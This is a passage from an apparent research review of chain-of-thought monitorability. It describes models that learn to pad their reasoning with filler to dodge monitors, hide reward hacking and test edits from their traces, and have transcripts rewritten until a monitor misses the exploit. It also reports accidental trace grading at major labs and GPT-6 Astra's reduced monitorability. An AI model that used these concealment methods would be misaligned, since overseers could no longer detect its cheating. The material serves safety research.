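The main monitors cut the reasoning trace off partway, made the model answer at once, and checked whether that answer matched its final one, rather than reading the trace for signs of intent. A model that cheats by writing in the expected result can give that result from the start, whereas an honest solution should take some working out, so an early match counted as suspicious. One version cut the trace at five points, and the other cut it only once, a quarter of the way through. Before training, both distinguished cheating from honest attempts moderately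 well.

Zhou and Tao then penalized early commitment during training and ran each version with three seeds. The last row of the table shows a single run without a monitor.

| Monitor | Seed | Median suspicion score | Cheating | Honest success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five cuts | 0 | 0 | 16% | 42% |
| Five cuts | 1 | 0 | 94% | 1% |
| Five cuts | 2 | 0 | 88% | 3% |
| One cut | 0 | 0 | 93% | 1% |
| One cut | 1 | 0 | 13% | 30% |
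| One cut | 2 | 0 | 9% | 34% |
| None | – | 1 | 98% | 0% |

All six monitored runs ended with the lowest possible median score, though their cheating rates ranged from 9% to 94%. The average scores didn't indicate how much a run cheated either. With the one-cut monitor, the run that cheated most had the lowest average.

In the runs with heavy cheating, the models had learned to begin their reasoning with filler. In one run, all 128 traces that the researchers examined began with a sentence about how "we will carefully read the given testing cases". The filler took up the part of the trace before the cut, so the model had not yet committed to an answer when the monitor tested it. The model then wrote in the expected result as before.

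The setup made stalling easy because a formatting rule required at least 40 words of reasoning, which left room for filler, and the penalty depended only on whether an attempt committed earlier than others at the same task. Three seeds per monitor are too few to estimate how often training goes wrong, and the three better runs might have turned to cheating if the experiment had continued past step 120. But the study only needed to show that the same low score can accompany very different behaviour, and a few runs are enough to show that.

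A third monitor didn't work during training, so the model didn't have to evade it. It was a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, and before training it had distinguished cheating from honest attempts better than the other two monitors. Zhou and Tao had tested it on the activity at the end of the model's code. During training, it read the activity slightly later, after a short added exchange in which the model said it had answered truthfully. There its score was practically zero from the first recorded step, whatever the model did. All three runs ended with at least 95% cheating.

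### What a quiet monitor shows

When a monitor raises no flags, the model is not producing the kind of trace it detects, but the model may still be cheating. How likely that is depends on the monitor's current recall, the share of cheating runs it flags. Suppose a model cheats in half of its runs and the monitor flags 1% of the honest ones. If recall is 95%, only about 5% of the unflagged runs are cheats. If training has reduced recall to 5%, about 49% are, compared with 50% if there were no monitor.

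Fewer flags can mean less cheating, better concealment or both. Baker and colleagues observed both in a single run. A developer who sees only the flags can't tell how much of the drop comes from each. The problem is worst when the monitor is part of the reward, because training then reinforces anything that reduces the flags, including concealment.

Keeping a second monitor out of training may give only partial protection. When Wong and colleagues trained models against one language-model judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. Three other judges not used in training lost between 30 and 34 points on the same work. Tricks that fool one judge apparently fool others too, at least when the judges are similar.

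A better check is to examine the work itself, by restoring the original tests or running hidden ones. The retests in Chicago similarly showed which pupils had learned the material. These checks make it possible to measure a monitor's recall, the share of cheating it flags, which is needed to interpret an absence of flags. But they are available mainly for tasks with a known loophole or a second way to verify the answer. A developer who had an easy and complete check for every task could use it as the reward.

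For this reason, Baker and colleagues recommend that developers avoid putting strong optimization pressure on the trace, even at the expense of some of the honest solutions that their second model gained. The monitor in the baseline run was just as fallible, but the model got no reward for evading it.

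## Indirect and accidental pressure on reasoning

A developer who keeps the monitor's judgments out of the reward, as Baker and colleagues recommend, can still put pressure on the reasoning trace in other ways. Length limits and readability filters make some traces more likely than others. A programming error can also show the trace to a grader meant to see only the output. Some of these pressures are harmless, but others teach a model to leave its exploits out of the trace.

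### When two rewards conflict

Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed a way to tell harmful pressures from harmless ones before training starts. They divide the reward into a part that depends only on the output, such as whether the code passes its tests, and a part that depends only on the text of the trace. The output reward shapes the work the model does to reach a result, while the trace reward shapes only the wording of the trace.

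The two rewards conflict when a trace can't score well if it describes the work that earns the output reward. This happened when Baker and colleagues trained a model against a monitor. The model could earn the reward by editing the tests, but lost it if the trace revealed the edit.

The rewards are independent when a reasoning trace can score well and still describe what the model is doing. For example, a model rewarded for reasoning in capital letters can write in capitals that it will hack the unit tests, so the monitor loses no information.

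The trace reward and the output reward are aligned when earning the trace reward requires the model to do work that also improves the output. For example, a grader can reward sound steps in a derivation, and a model that writes sound steps will reach the right answer more often.

The researchers predicted that conflicting rewards would lower monitorability, independent ones would not affect it and aligned ones would improve it. They tested this on two tasks. In one, the model had to plant a backdoor (a hidden weakness) in code, and the monitor looked for reasoning about the backdoor. In the other, the model had to follow a sequence of coin flips and give the final state. A length penalty conflicted with the coin task because the model needed to write down its progress. It resorted to terse abbreviations that a reader could no longer understand.

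Monitorability collapsed under conflicting rewards and stayed high under the others. Conflicting rewards were also much harder to train on, which suggests models' reasoning stops being informative only under strong pressure. The researchers think this explains why some earlier experiments produced no concealment even though the reward favoured it.

To apply the account, a developer has to know which behaviour earns the most output reward. A penalty for mentioning cheating conflicts with the output reward if even one task has a loophole, but not if honest work is the only way to pass. Developers use monitors largely because they don't know where the loopholes are.

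The account also assumes that the trace is informative and that the model does important reasoning in it. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* shows what can happen otherwise. In one of its tasks, models scored two answers that people had rated equally good, one by a Gemini model and one by a Claude model. The reward favoured higher scores for Gemini, and there was no reward on the trace for it to conflict with. After training, the models gave biased scores at least 93% of the time, while control models trained on the correct reward never did. The traces rarely mentioned who had written the answers, and a stronger monitor caught no more of the bias than a weaker one.

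The models might have disclosed little in their reasoning because the reward contradicted their instructions. To check, the researchers removed the word limit from the prompt in the task that rewarded exceeding it, so long answers no longer broke a stated rule. Monitorability fell for two of the three models. It rose for the third, from 0.23 to 0.37 on the g-mean² scale, because its traces listed many topics to cover, which indicated that the answer would be long.

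### Concealment on tasks outside training

A penalty on one task can also change what a model writes on another. A separate team tested this with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, two small open models, on multiple-choice questions that came with leaked information. The instructions told the model to ignore the leak, but the reward went to the answer it favoured. The team used four datasets:

- exam questions with leaked grader scores that pointed to a wrong answer;
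- factual questions from a user who had already stated a belief, where the reward went to agreeing;
- choices between pieces of code, where a faulty piece passed a narrow set of leaked tests;
- moral choices in which the corrupt option benefited the user.

In each run, the team trained on three of the four datasets plus 800 ordinary exam questions and tested on the fourth, holding out each dataset in turn. It also tested the models on a fifth dataset, never used in training, in which users stated false and dangerous medical beliefs.

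During training, a language model overseer penalized the models for revealing that they had used the leak. It judged the trace in some runs and only the summary that the trained model wrote for the user after reasoning in others.

When the overseer judged the trace, the models exploited the leak almost every time on the training tasks, and the monitor flagged almost none of the traces. The models also kept cheating without writing about it on the omitted dataset and the medical questions, so they had apparently learned a general habit of leaving their cheating out of the trace.

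The runs with a penalty on the summary gave a similar result, although the reward did not depend on whether the trace mentioned the leak. On a medical test question about burns, a model trained this way expressed doubt about basic first aid in its trace and then chose the essential oils that the user believed in.

A penalty on the summary also affects the trace, probably for two reasons. First, the same model writes both, so a habit it learns in one can carry over to the other. Second, the summary follows from the trace. Suppose the model admits using the leak in 60% of summaries when its trace mentions the leak, but in only 5% when the trace doesn't. The penalty then falls 12 times as often on runs with traces that mention the leak, and training makes those traces rarer.

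Some of the concealed traces would look odd to an attentive reader. In these, the model either claimed to be confused and reached the rewarded answer by what looked like a random guess, or wrote about irrelevant matters such as the grammar of the question. Other traces read like ordinary work on the problem and never mentioned the leak, so a monitor would have little evidence that the model had used it.

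The published graphs show the clearest cases from four runs, so they show that concealment can spread, but not how often. The leak also sat in a marked block of text, which the models might have learned to recognise. When the team blended it into the question, concealment still spread, but less strongly. With the larger model, it spread to the omitted code and grader-score questions but not to the factual beliefs, and the results for the moral choices were inconsistent.

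The models could also use these leaks without reasoning in writing, so the experiment can't show whether concealment would spread to exploits that take planning. Still, the result for summaries is a concern for developers, because nearly all of them train their models to produce outputs that people like.

### Google's accidental penalty

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, separate from its production models, in which a penalty for exploits had accidentally applied to the trace. Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61% rarer, while features of the solutions that tend to go with hacking became 26% more common. The share of exploits that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end.

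A developer who tracked only the wording would have thought that cheating had fallen by more than half. If the solution features are a fair guide to the number of exploits, 100 exploits at the start became 126 at the end:

- at the start, 11 unmentioned and 89 mentioned;
- at the end, 46 unmentioned and 80 mentioned.

On this estimate, unmentioned exploits quadrupled, but mentioned ones fell by only about 10%, far less than the 61% fall in the use of hacking terms. The model may still have mentioned most exploits but in fewer or milder words, or it may have stopped discussing exploits that it wasn't going to use.

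Google also did a comparable run in which the grader no longer had access to the trace. In that run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. The penalty therefore probably caused the change in wording, since ordinary training on similar tasks didn't produce it.

The loss was smaller than in the deliberate experiment by Baker and colleagues, where the monitor's recall fell almost to zero. At the end of Google's run, nearly two-thirds of the exploits still appeared in the trace. But the penalty doesn't seem to have made the model more honest, since the signs of hacking in its solutions increased.

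### Anthropic's errors

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, discloses that a technical error in training gave the code that calculates rewards access to the trace in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes (attempts at a task). The error was confined to office work, tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. In some cases the trace went to a preference model, which scores responses by how much people would probably like them. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the company went on to use all three models.

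Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed the model's reasoning, but thinks it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets. In one test, a model has to complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. Among runs with long traces, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to 3.8% for Mythos Preview. The error may have contributed to this rise, but Mythos Preview was also far more capable than the earlier models.

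Two other kinds of pressure were not accidental. Anthropic fine-tuned Mythos Preview on some transcripts from earlier models, and the tools it used to filter those transcripts could see the reasoning trace. Those earlier models had also learned from still older ones, and the oldest had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Pressure that a developer has abandoned can therefore still affect a new model through its training data.

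Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model's trace shows all of its reasoning. Its safety case relies on the weaker claim that if a topic doesn't appear legibly in the trace, the model probably isn't reasoning about it through a long series of steps. This provides some reassurance about elaborate plots, but not about simple exploits.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* counts three incidents. With Claude Opus 4, Anthropic seems not to have clearly decided whether to avoid training against the chain of thought. With Opus 4.6, a separate error affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes, mostly near the end of training. The third incident was the error that affected 8% of episodes.

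Redwood argues that a simple audit would probably have caught that last one. Someone could have taken 100 episodes at random and looked at exactly what the reward code received. With 8% of episodes affected, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.9998.

The same audit would have had less than a 1% chance of finding the earlier, rarer error. To find that error, a developer could edit the trace in many stored episodes, changing nothing else, and check whether the reward changes. Redwood estimates that one person should have been able to notice the larger error in a few hours, and that a fairly reliable process for preventing such errors would have taken a couple of weeks. Redwood had no inside knowledge of how Anthropic organises this work, and describes its account of what went wrong as speculation.

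Ryan Greenblatt, a Redwood researcher, thinks Anthropic's models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, but he doubts that the accidents are the main cause. He attributes the difference largely to Anthropic's models not distinguishing sharply between the trace and the output. If he is right, training that improves the output would also tidy the trace, much as the penalty on summaries did in the Qwen experiment.

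### OpenAI's disclosure and Redwood's review

The same Redwood article praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' traces out of the reward. OpenAI later built a system that automatically detects when graders have been shown traces by mistake. It ran the system on past training runs and found that this had happened during part of the training of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the episodes.

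Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's evidence for concluding that the error probably hadn't done much harm. OpenAI found no clear difference between the scores that graders gave with and without access to the trace. It also found that monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected part of training. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and saw no effect on the monitorability score, but it didn't repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

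Both findings are evidence against a large effect. Comparing graders could still miss a small one, because even graders that can't see the trace disagree with one another when their instructions are worded slightly differently. Redwood thinks this might plausibly happen 3% of the time, in which case an extra 1% of disagreement caused by the trace could go unnoticed.

A small effect might still matter if it fell entirely on one rare kind of statement. In Redwood's example, the model mentions a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader marks it down each time. The model learns to stop mentioning the goal, but its traces otherwise stay the same, so the monitorability score doesn't change.

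This would involve 1.5% × 0.1% of all episodes, or 15 in a million. Redwood's review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake, and argues that training on this scale could exceed the training in almost all published research on concealment. The correction weakens the argument but doesn't refute it. If GPT-5.4 Thinking was trained on ten trillion tokens (words or word fragments), as Redwood guesses, the scenario would still involve about 150 million tokens. OpenAI knows the true scale but treats it as commercially sensitive.

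OpenAI also ran experiments to see how much pressure it took to change traces. In all but one experiment, more samples came under pressure than in the training of any affected released model, and the properties OpenAI measured didn't change substantially. Redwood finds this convincing for those properties, which included how confident the reasoning sounded. But rare admissions might respond to training at a different speed.

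Overall, the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that Redwood would otherwise have had about releasing the models. Redwood put the chance that the training had taught them to suppress signs of dangerous goals at perhaps 3%. Even if it had, Redwood expected the reasoning trace to reveal most attempts at damaging actions, because the model would still have to work out what to do. The bigger problem would be losing early evidence that a model had such goals.

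Redwood had to take much of what OpenAI said on trust. OpenAI answered Redwood's most important questions and added the answers to the published post, but some claims still depend on evidence that OpenAI hasn't shared, so a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively would have no reason to be convinced.

The results from Google and OpenAI are compatible. Google's penalty targeted exploits that the output reward favoured, so the two conflicted directly. At OpenAI, seeing the trace barely changed the graders' scores, so there was little pressure of any kind.

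### Repairs, length limits and ratings

A developer can also favour concealment by fixing the exploits that its monitor finds. Korbak and colleagues warn that this may put evolutionary pressure on traces over many training runs, even if no single run rewards concealment. Suppose a set of training tasks contains 100 exploits, and the model describes 60 of them in its trace but uses the other 40 without comment. If the monitor catches 95% of the first group and 5% of the second, the developer will fix 57 + 2 = 59. The model doesn't mention 38 of the 41 that remain, so the share of unmentioned exploits rises from 40% to 93%.

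The repairs are still worthwhile, because the tasks now contain fewer than half as many exploits. But later runs can reward only the exploits that remain, so the model mostly practices cheating without mentioning it in its reasoning.

Anthropic's tests of its own training monitor suggest which exploits would survive monitoring. The monitor reliably caught about 90% of a set of realistic exploits. Those it missed included doing only the part of a task that the grader checks, and stating a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepts it. Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of exploits that the monitor had caught. After a single rewrite, the monitor still caught every exploit often enough to treat it as a severe problem. When Mythos Preview had up to ten rounds of rewriting and could read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the exploits fell below that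 threshold.

Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically harsh because it doesn't train models against this monitor. It does act on what the monitor finds, but with some precautions. It looks for the underlying cause, such as a faulty reward, and builds a separate evaluation to test the fix. It then trains on data that differs from both that evaluation and the original cases.

After early versions of Mythos Preview overstepped their permissions in internal use, Anthropic also added training tasks that rewarded the model only for avoiding this behaviour, not for finishing the job. A model gains nothing from a covert violation in these tasks, so they give it no reason to conceal one.

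Length penalties, which developers use to make reasoning cheaper, can also remove admissions that a model doesn't need for the task. Anwar and colleagues list compression of the trace and training on synthetic documents among the ways that training can make what a model writes differ from what it does. A model trained on documents that describe a monitor may start to conceal things from that monitor, even if no reward depended on the trace.

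Ratings from users can have a similar effect. Users who can read the trace may rate a response lower because the reasoning looks muddled or alarming, even when the answer is good. If the developer trains on those ratings, directly or through a preference model, it rewards traces that look reassuring. A trace in which the model admits to an exploit is likely to score poorly, so the training unintentionally discourages such admissions, much as a penalty from a monitor would.

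### What open-weight developers disclose

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI say that grading the trace should be avoided, but several developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have done it on purpose. The table shows what they disclosed about six models, all released by late 2025.

| Model | Disclosed pressure on the trace | Left unclear |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Filtering for readability; reward for keeping to one language; harmlessness grader that read the trace | Whether a model that judged some of the training examples saw their traces |
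| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | Filtering out traces that showed guesswork, contradicted the answer or made no sense | Whether later training on human preferences covered the trace |
| MiniMax-M1 | Heavy training of the trace against a reward model | – |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | Severe length penalty, leaving at most a paragraph of reasoning | Whether the grader in the last stage saw the trace |
| GLM-4.5 (Zhipu AI) | – | What pressure applied to the three specialist models that it combines |
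| Llama Nemotron (Nvidia) | – | Whether the preference grader saw the trace |

DeepSeek's language reward is probably independent of the task reward, since a model can describe an exploit in one language as easily as in two. The harmlessness grader is riskier. DeepSeek applied its helpfulness grader only to the output, but it applied the harmlessness grader to the reasoning trace as well, so a model could earn more reward by keeping a harmful intention out of the trace.

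Alibaba's filter for guesswork removes examples in which the model admits to guessing but keeps those in which it guessed and wrote a confident justification. If some of the answers came from exploits, the filter would favour the examples that concealed them.

MiniMax's reward model gave higher scores to longer reasoning traces, so the model it graded learned to game the metric by writing more. The company had to keep recalibrating the reward model during training.

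Anyone who runs an open model can read its full reasoning traces, though customers of a closed model often can't. But a firm that doesn't know how the developer trained the model's reasoning can't tell whether a trace with no sign of metric gaming reflects honest work or training that filtered out the admissions.

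## Why newer models reveal less in their reasoning

A reasoning trace can become less informative even if no grader ever sees it. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it warned that the model's traces contained less incriminating information than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, OpenAI said it was fairly confident that it had put no significant direct pressure on the traces by grading them.

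Models can reveal less in their reasoning as two abilities grow. First, they can solve harder problems without writing out the steps, so less has to appear in the trace. The second ability is controllability, which means shaping the trace on request, for example by leaving out a topic. A model that can do this when a user asks might also be able to leave out an admission that would count against it.

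### Low scores in March 2026

OpenAI began tracking controllability while it was still very low. In March 2026, its paper *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced CoT-Control, a collection of more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combines a problem from an established benchmark, such as a hard science question or a software repair, with an instruction about how to reason. The model might have to reason entirely in lowercase, avoid certain keywords related to the problem, or add a given word to every sentence. A model's score is the share of its reasoning traces that follow the instruction.

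The 13 reasoning models in the study scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. They usually interpreted the instructions correctly, and many noted in the trace that they were breaking an instruction but kept doing so. They had far more control over their final answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such instructions in 61.9% of its final answers but in only 2.7% of its traces.

Larger models did somewhat better in two families of open-weight models, though the advantage tapered off at the largest sizes. Longer reasoning lowered the scores, which may be partly because it gives a model more chances to slip, at least when an instruction applies to every sentence. If a model has a 99% chance of obeying in any one sentence, it will obey throughout 20 sentences 82% of the time (0.99²⁰), but throughout 200 sentences only 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰).

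Reinforcement learning also seemed to help by lowering controllability. The controllability of OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, fell by more than a factor of ten as it trained on mathematics. The researchers then used an automated search to find prompts that raised the scores, but the gains mostly disappeared on new kinds of instruction.

OpenAI took these results as good news, since a model that can't keep its reasoning in lowercase probably can't keep a plan out of it either. That inference is reasonable but indirect, because the models had no reason of their own to hide anything, and avoiding a word is a different skill from avoiding an admission. OpenAI also conceded that it didn't know why the scores were so low or whether they would stay low, and promised to report controllability for its future leading models as an early warning.

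### From 1.7% to 60.9%

The warning came six months later. The table shows how often three OpenAI models followed the instruction in traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens.

| Model | Traces that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

OpenAI compared traces of similar length because longer ones are harder to control. The increase appeared in all three question sets and all eight types of instruction. The three models were given the same test, but these figures cover only question-answering tasks with traces in one length range, so they aren't directly comparable with the 15.4% maximum from March.

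The table may understate the change because Astra generally writes less than GPT-5.6 Sol, so it would usually have a shorter trace to control on the same problem.

In one example, OpenAI asked models which official people knew as the "masked man on the white horse" and told them to think about anything else. GPT-5.5 deliberated at length about the instruction before turning to the question. Astra wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk and a ceramic mug near a window, then gave the correct answer. It could leave the question out of its trace because it didn't need the trace to recall the answer. Doing the same would be much harder on a problem that takes pages of working.

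The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, also tested Astra before its release. Astra followed the instruction in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Control again weakened considerably over longer reasoning.

### Mathematics without written working

AISI also measured how much mathematics models can do without writing out any working. It rated competition problems by how long a strong student would need to solve them, then found the difficulty at which a model that had to answer immediately got half of them right. That difficulty, measured in minutes of the student's work, is the model's time horizon.

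Before the release, AISI put Astra's horizon at 30.9 minutes and GPT-5.6 Sol's at 3.6, a difference of more than eightfold.

AISI returned to the subject in December. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) drew on the institute's pre-release tests of leading models and concluded that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the findings, reports that Astra's horizon is about 40 minutes, compared with at most about 6 minutes for every model tested earlier. According to the article, AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

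These horizons are rough estimates. AISI warned in September that Astra's might be too high because some of the problems could have been in its training data. A separate analysis, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, had too few hard problems to measure Astra properly, because Astra did so well on the longer problems in an existing benchmark. It estimates that Astra's horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes, and almost certainly between 8 minutes and an hour. Even 8 minutes would be more than twice AISI's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol.

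OpenAI has no plans to offer Astra in a mode that skips reasoning, but Astra can write a very short or empty trace even when reasoning is switched on. A developer who relied on models needing to write out their reasoning would therefore have to assume that models can now carry out more exploits without writing a plan.

It is hard to tell from mathematics how much more gaming newer models could do without writing down their reasoning. A competition problem includes all the necessary information and has a single answer, whereas an agent that wants to game a set of tests may first have to explore the code and try things that fail. The agent may be able to react to each result without writing anything, but a 30-minute horizon in mathematics doesn't show that it could carry out a 30-minute act of sabotage that way.

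### What Astra leaves out

OpenAI also ran Astra through an updated version of the monitorability tests it introduced in 2025. A monitor that read only the traces scored lower on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most trace lengths, though the gap narrowed as the traces got longer. A monitor that saw both the traces and the actions also did worse on Astra in most cases.

A monitor given only actions and outputs did better on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of this improvement was real, but in one coding test it came from the monitor's false alarms about Sol.

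Most of the loss came from Astra's shorter traces, which often left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needed. The difference was especially large at medium reasoning effort because Astra wrote much less than GPT-5.6 Sol and produced more empty or nearly empty traces. A firm that chooses a lower setting to save money may therefore lose more evidence than the comparisons at equal length suggest.

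In Impossible Coding Tasks, the test closest to metric gaming, short reasoning traces from Astra were harder to monitor than equally short ones from GPT-5.6 Sol. When Astra worked around a constraint, it often described the change as ordinary restructuring of the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely to write that it was bypassing the constraint. OpenAI attributes most of the difference to where the monitor drew the line between acceptable and unacceptable code, and the rest to Astra's milder wording. It considers that wording consistent with more motivated reasoning, but not proof of deliberate concealment. The difference mostly disappeared in longer traces.

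Astra remained harder to monitor on two tests even when it wrote at length. One test covered destructive actions. In the other, a patient's opinion influenced Astra's answers to health questions, but the trace gave what looked like an independent medical reason. However, Astra's final answers cited the opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. A monitor that read only the trace would have missed an influence that Astra had acknowledged to the user.

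AISI found Astra's traces generally understandable but more compressed than those of earlier models, with more unclear phrases. It also had preliminary evidence that the traces became less legible later in long tasks. Customers may see only summaries of the reasoning, and AISI noted that these were missing for up to 80% of the reasoning on long simulated cyberattacks, which would make it hard for an outside firm to do its own monitoring.

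A model that is aware of a monitor may also disclose less in its reasoning trace. Monitors that see both the trace and the model's actions remain more reliable than those that see only the trace.

OpenAI released Astra anyway because its tests suggested that the model misbehaves less. In one simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misconduct as GPT-5.6 Sol. But a monitor that misses more misconduct also raises fewer flags. To explain the whole difference, the monitor would have to catch half as large a share of Astra's misconduct as of Sol's. That seems unlikely, because OpenAI's tests indicate that many highly destructive actions are conspicuous without the reasoning trace. A smaller decline could still explain part of the drop in flags, particularly for subtle misconduct that looks like an honest mistake. OpenAI's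 other tests of Astra's behaviour are stronger evidence, at least where they check what the model did without relying on its reasoning.

### How training affects the two abilities

In November, OpenAI published a study of where the two abilities come from. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) examines the influence of pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models.

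Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Researchers measure how well the resulting "base model" predicts by its perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of log *p*),

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

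Wang and colleagues found that lower perplexity improves a model's ability to reason without writing out the steps. This is probably because good prediction often requires some problem-solving. For example, a model can best predict the number that follows a sum in a textbook if it can work out the sum before writing anything.

In early December, draganover (2026) reached a similar conclusion by compiling published evidence in the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*. draganover reports a strong correlation between a base model's perplexity and what the finished model can do without a reasoning trace, and urges every leading developer to publish its own figures. This correlation is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, since models with lower perplexity also tend to be newer and larger. If the relationship is causal, developers can't easily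 avoid it, because pretraining aims to lower perplexity.

Architecture also affects how well a model can reason without writing anything down. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, uses "depth" to mean the limit on how much a model can work out before it has to write something. Recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, raises this limit by processing the same text several times before the model writes the next token. Wang and colleagues found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without written working.

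Controllability can increase with reinforcement learning and with training on model-generated data. The reinforcement learning result is surprising because OLMo's controllability collapsed during training in the March study. Astra's controllability rose during training, which OpenAI hadn't seen in its previous models.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of the November study, had suggested a possible reason two months earlier in *An Alien Mind* (2026). He observes that models now reason while talking to people, working with other AIs and using tools. Developers have to supervise many of these exchanges, which blurs the boundary between the output they grade and the reasoning trace they try to leave alone. OLMo's training consisted of mathematics, where that boundary is much clearer. This could explain the different results, though the models also differ enormously in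 size and in nearly everything else about their training.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that both abilities are imperfect guides to monitorability. A model that can leave an exploit out of its trace might still write it down. But they expect the trends to make monitoring harder as models become more capable.

### The dispute over the cause

OpenAI attributes the drop in Astra's monitorability mainly to the model being more capable. It reports that Astra's greater control over its reasoning trace goes together with a greater ability to act without one, and it is quite confident that architecture changes don't explain the increase in control. OpenAI was still investigating when it published these views. Outsiders can't check what it says about the training, which matters because OpenAI has accidentally let graders see the trace before.

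Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, accepts that capability explains much of the decline but thinks the decline is too large for capability to explain all of it. He would have expected Astra, given its general abilities, to have a time horizon of 5 to 9 minutes for mathematics without written working, not 30. As far as he can tell, nobody predicted such a large fall in monitorability. He also notes that reinforcement learning used to reduce controllability and now seems to increase it. A steady gain in capability wouldn't obviously reverse that effect.

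The argument from the time horizon is uncertain because the true figure could be near 8 minutes, which is at the bottom of the independent estimate and within the range Mowshowitz expected. A figure of 15 minutes or more would still need explaining. The absence of predictions is also weak evidence, because researchers had been measuring these abilities for only a short time and had few earlier models from which to project a trend. The reversal is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on extrapolating a trend.

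Mowshowitz mainly suspects recurrent depth. *The Information*, a technology news outlet, reported just before the release that Astra used the technique. According to Hashim, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research warned that this might be the worst development for AI safety so far if the report was true. Pachocki replied that the depth of OpenAI's current leading models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That makes the most alarming interpretation, a model that does nearly all its reasoning internally, very unlikely. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the comparison doesn't show how much the depth changed between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, the two models between which the decline occurred.

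Newer models may also reveal less because the text they learn from now includes a great deal of discussion about how AI companies monitor reasoning. Mowshowitz also notes that the losses were concentrated in tests where the reasoning could count against the model, such as those on destructive actions. OpenAI's breakdown only partly supports this. On several of the tests with large losses, Astra was about as easy to monitor as GPT-5.6 Sol when it wrote traces of the same length, which suggests that brevity was the main problem. Brevity could itself be a way to hide reasoning, but Mowshowitz doesn't claim that the pattern rules out OpenAI's explanation.

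The November study brings the two sides somewhat closer. It identifies architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data as influences alongside better pretraining, so "greater capability" oversimplifies even OpenAI's own evidence. But it shows only that these factors can matter, not how much each mattered for Astra. To find out, OpenAI would have to compare versions of a model that differ in only one respect, such as recurrent depth. Training these versions is feasible for small models but extremely expensive at Astra's scale.

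Mowshowitz hopes OpenAI is wrong. A developer can undo a harmful choice of architecture or training data, but if greater capability is the cause, every company that builds a stronger model will face the same loss. OpenAI expects that a few more declines like this one would leave it much less confident that its current monitors could detect many kinds of misconduct.

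## Methods for keeping reasoning informative

The simplest way to keep a reasoning trace informative is to leave it out of the reward, but developers have reasons to grade it. Baker and colleagues point out that users find a model's reasoning useful, and that anything shown to them must comply with the developer's usage policies. If someone asks for help making a dangerous chemical, the model may write part of the method in its reasoning before refusing, and a developer may want to train it to leave such details out.

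Baker and colleagues suggest showing users a summary written by a separate model, which removes this reason for grading the trace. Using a separate model matters because when small Qwen models wrote their own summaries and lost reward for admissions in them, the admissions also disappeared from their traces. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* examines the same problem in training that grades only outputs. It introduces two changes that gave a better combination of monitorability and task performance than regular training.

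The developer can still use a monitor's flags to repair the faulty tasks, as OpenAI did with the early exit, without changing the model's score. Repairs may slightly favour exploits that the monitor can't see, though Baker and colleagues found no evidence of this.

Google's comparison run suggests that hiding the reasoning trace from the grader helps, but the decline in GPT-6 Astra's traces suggests that doing so removes only one cause of the problem.

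### The monitorability tax

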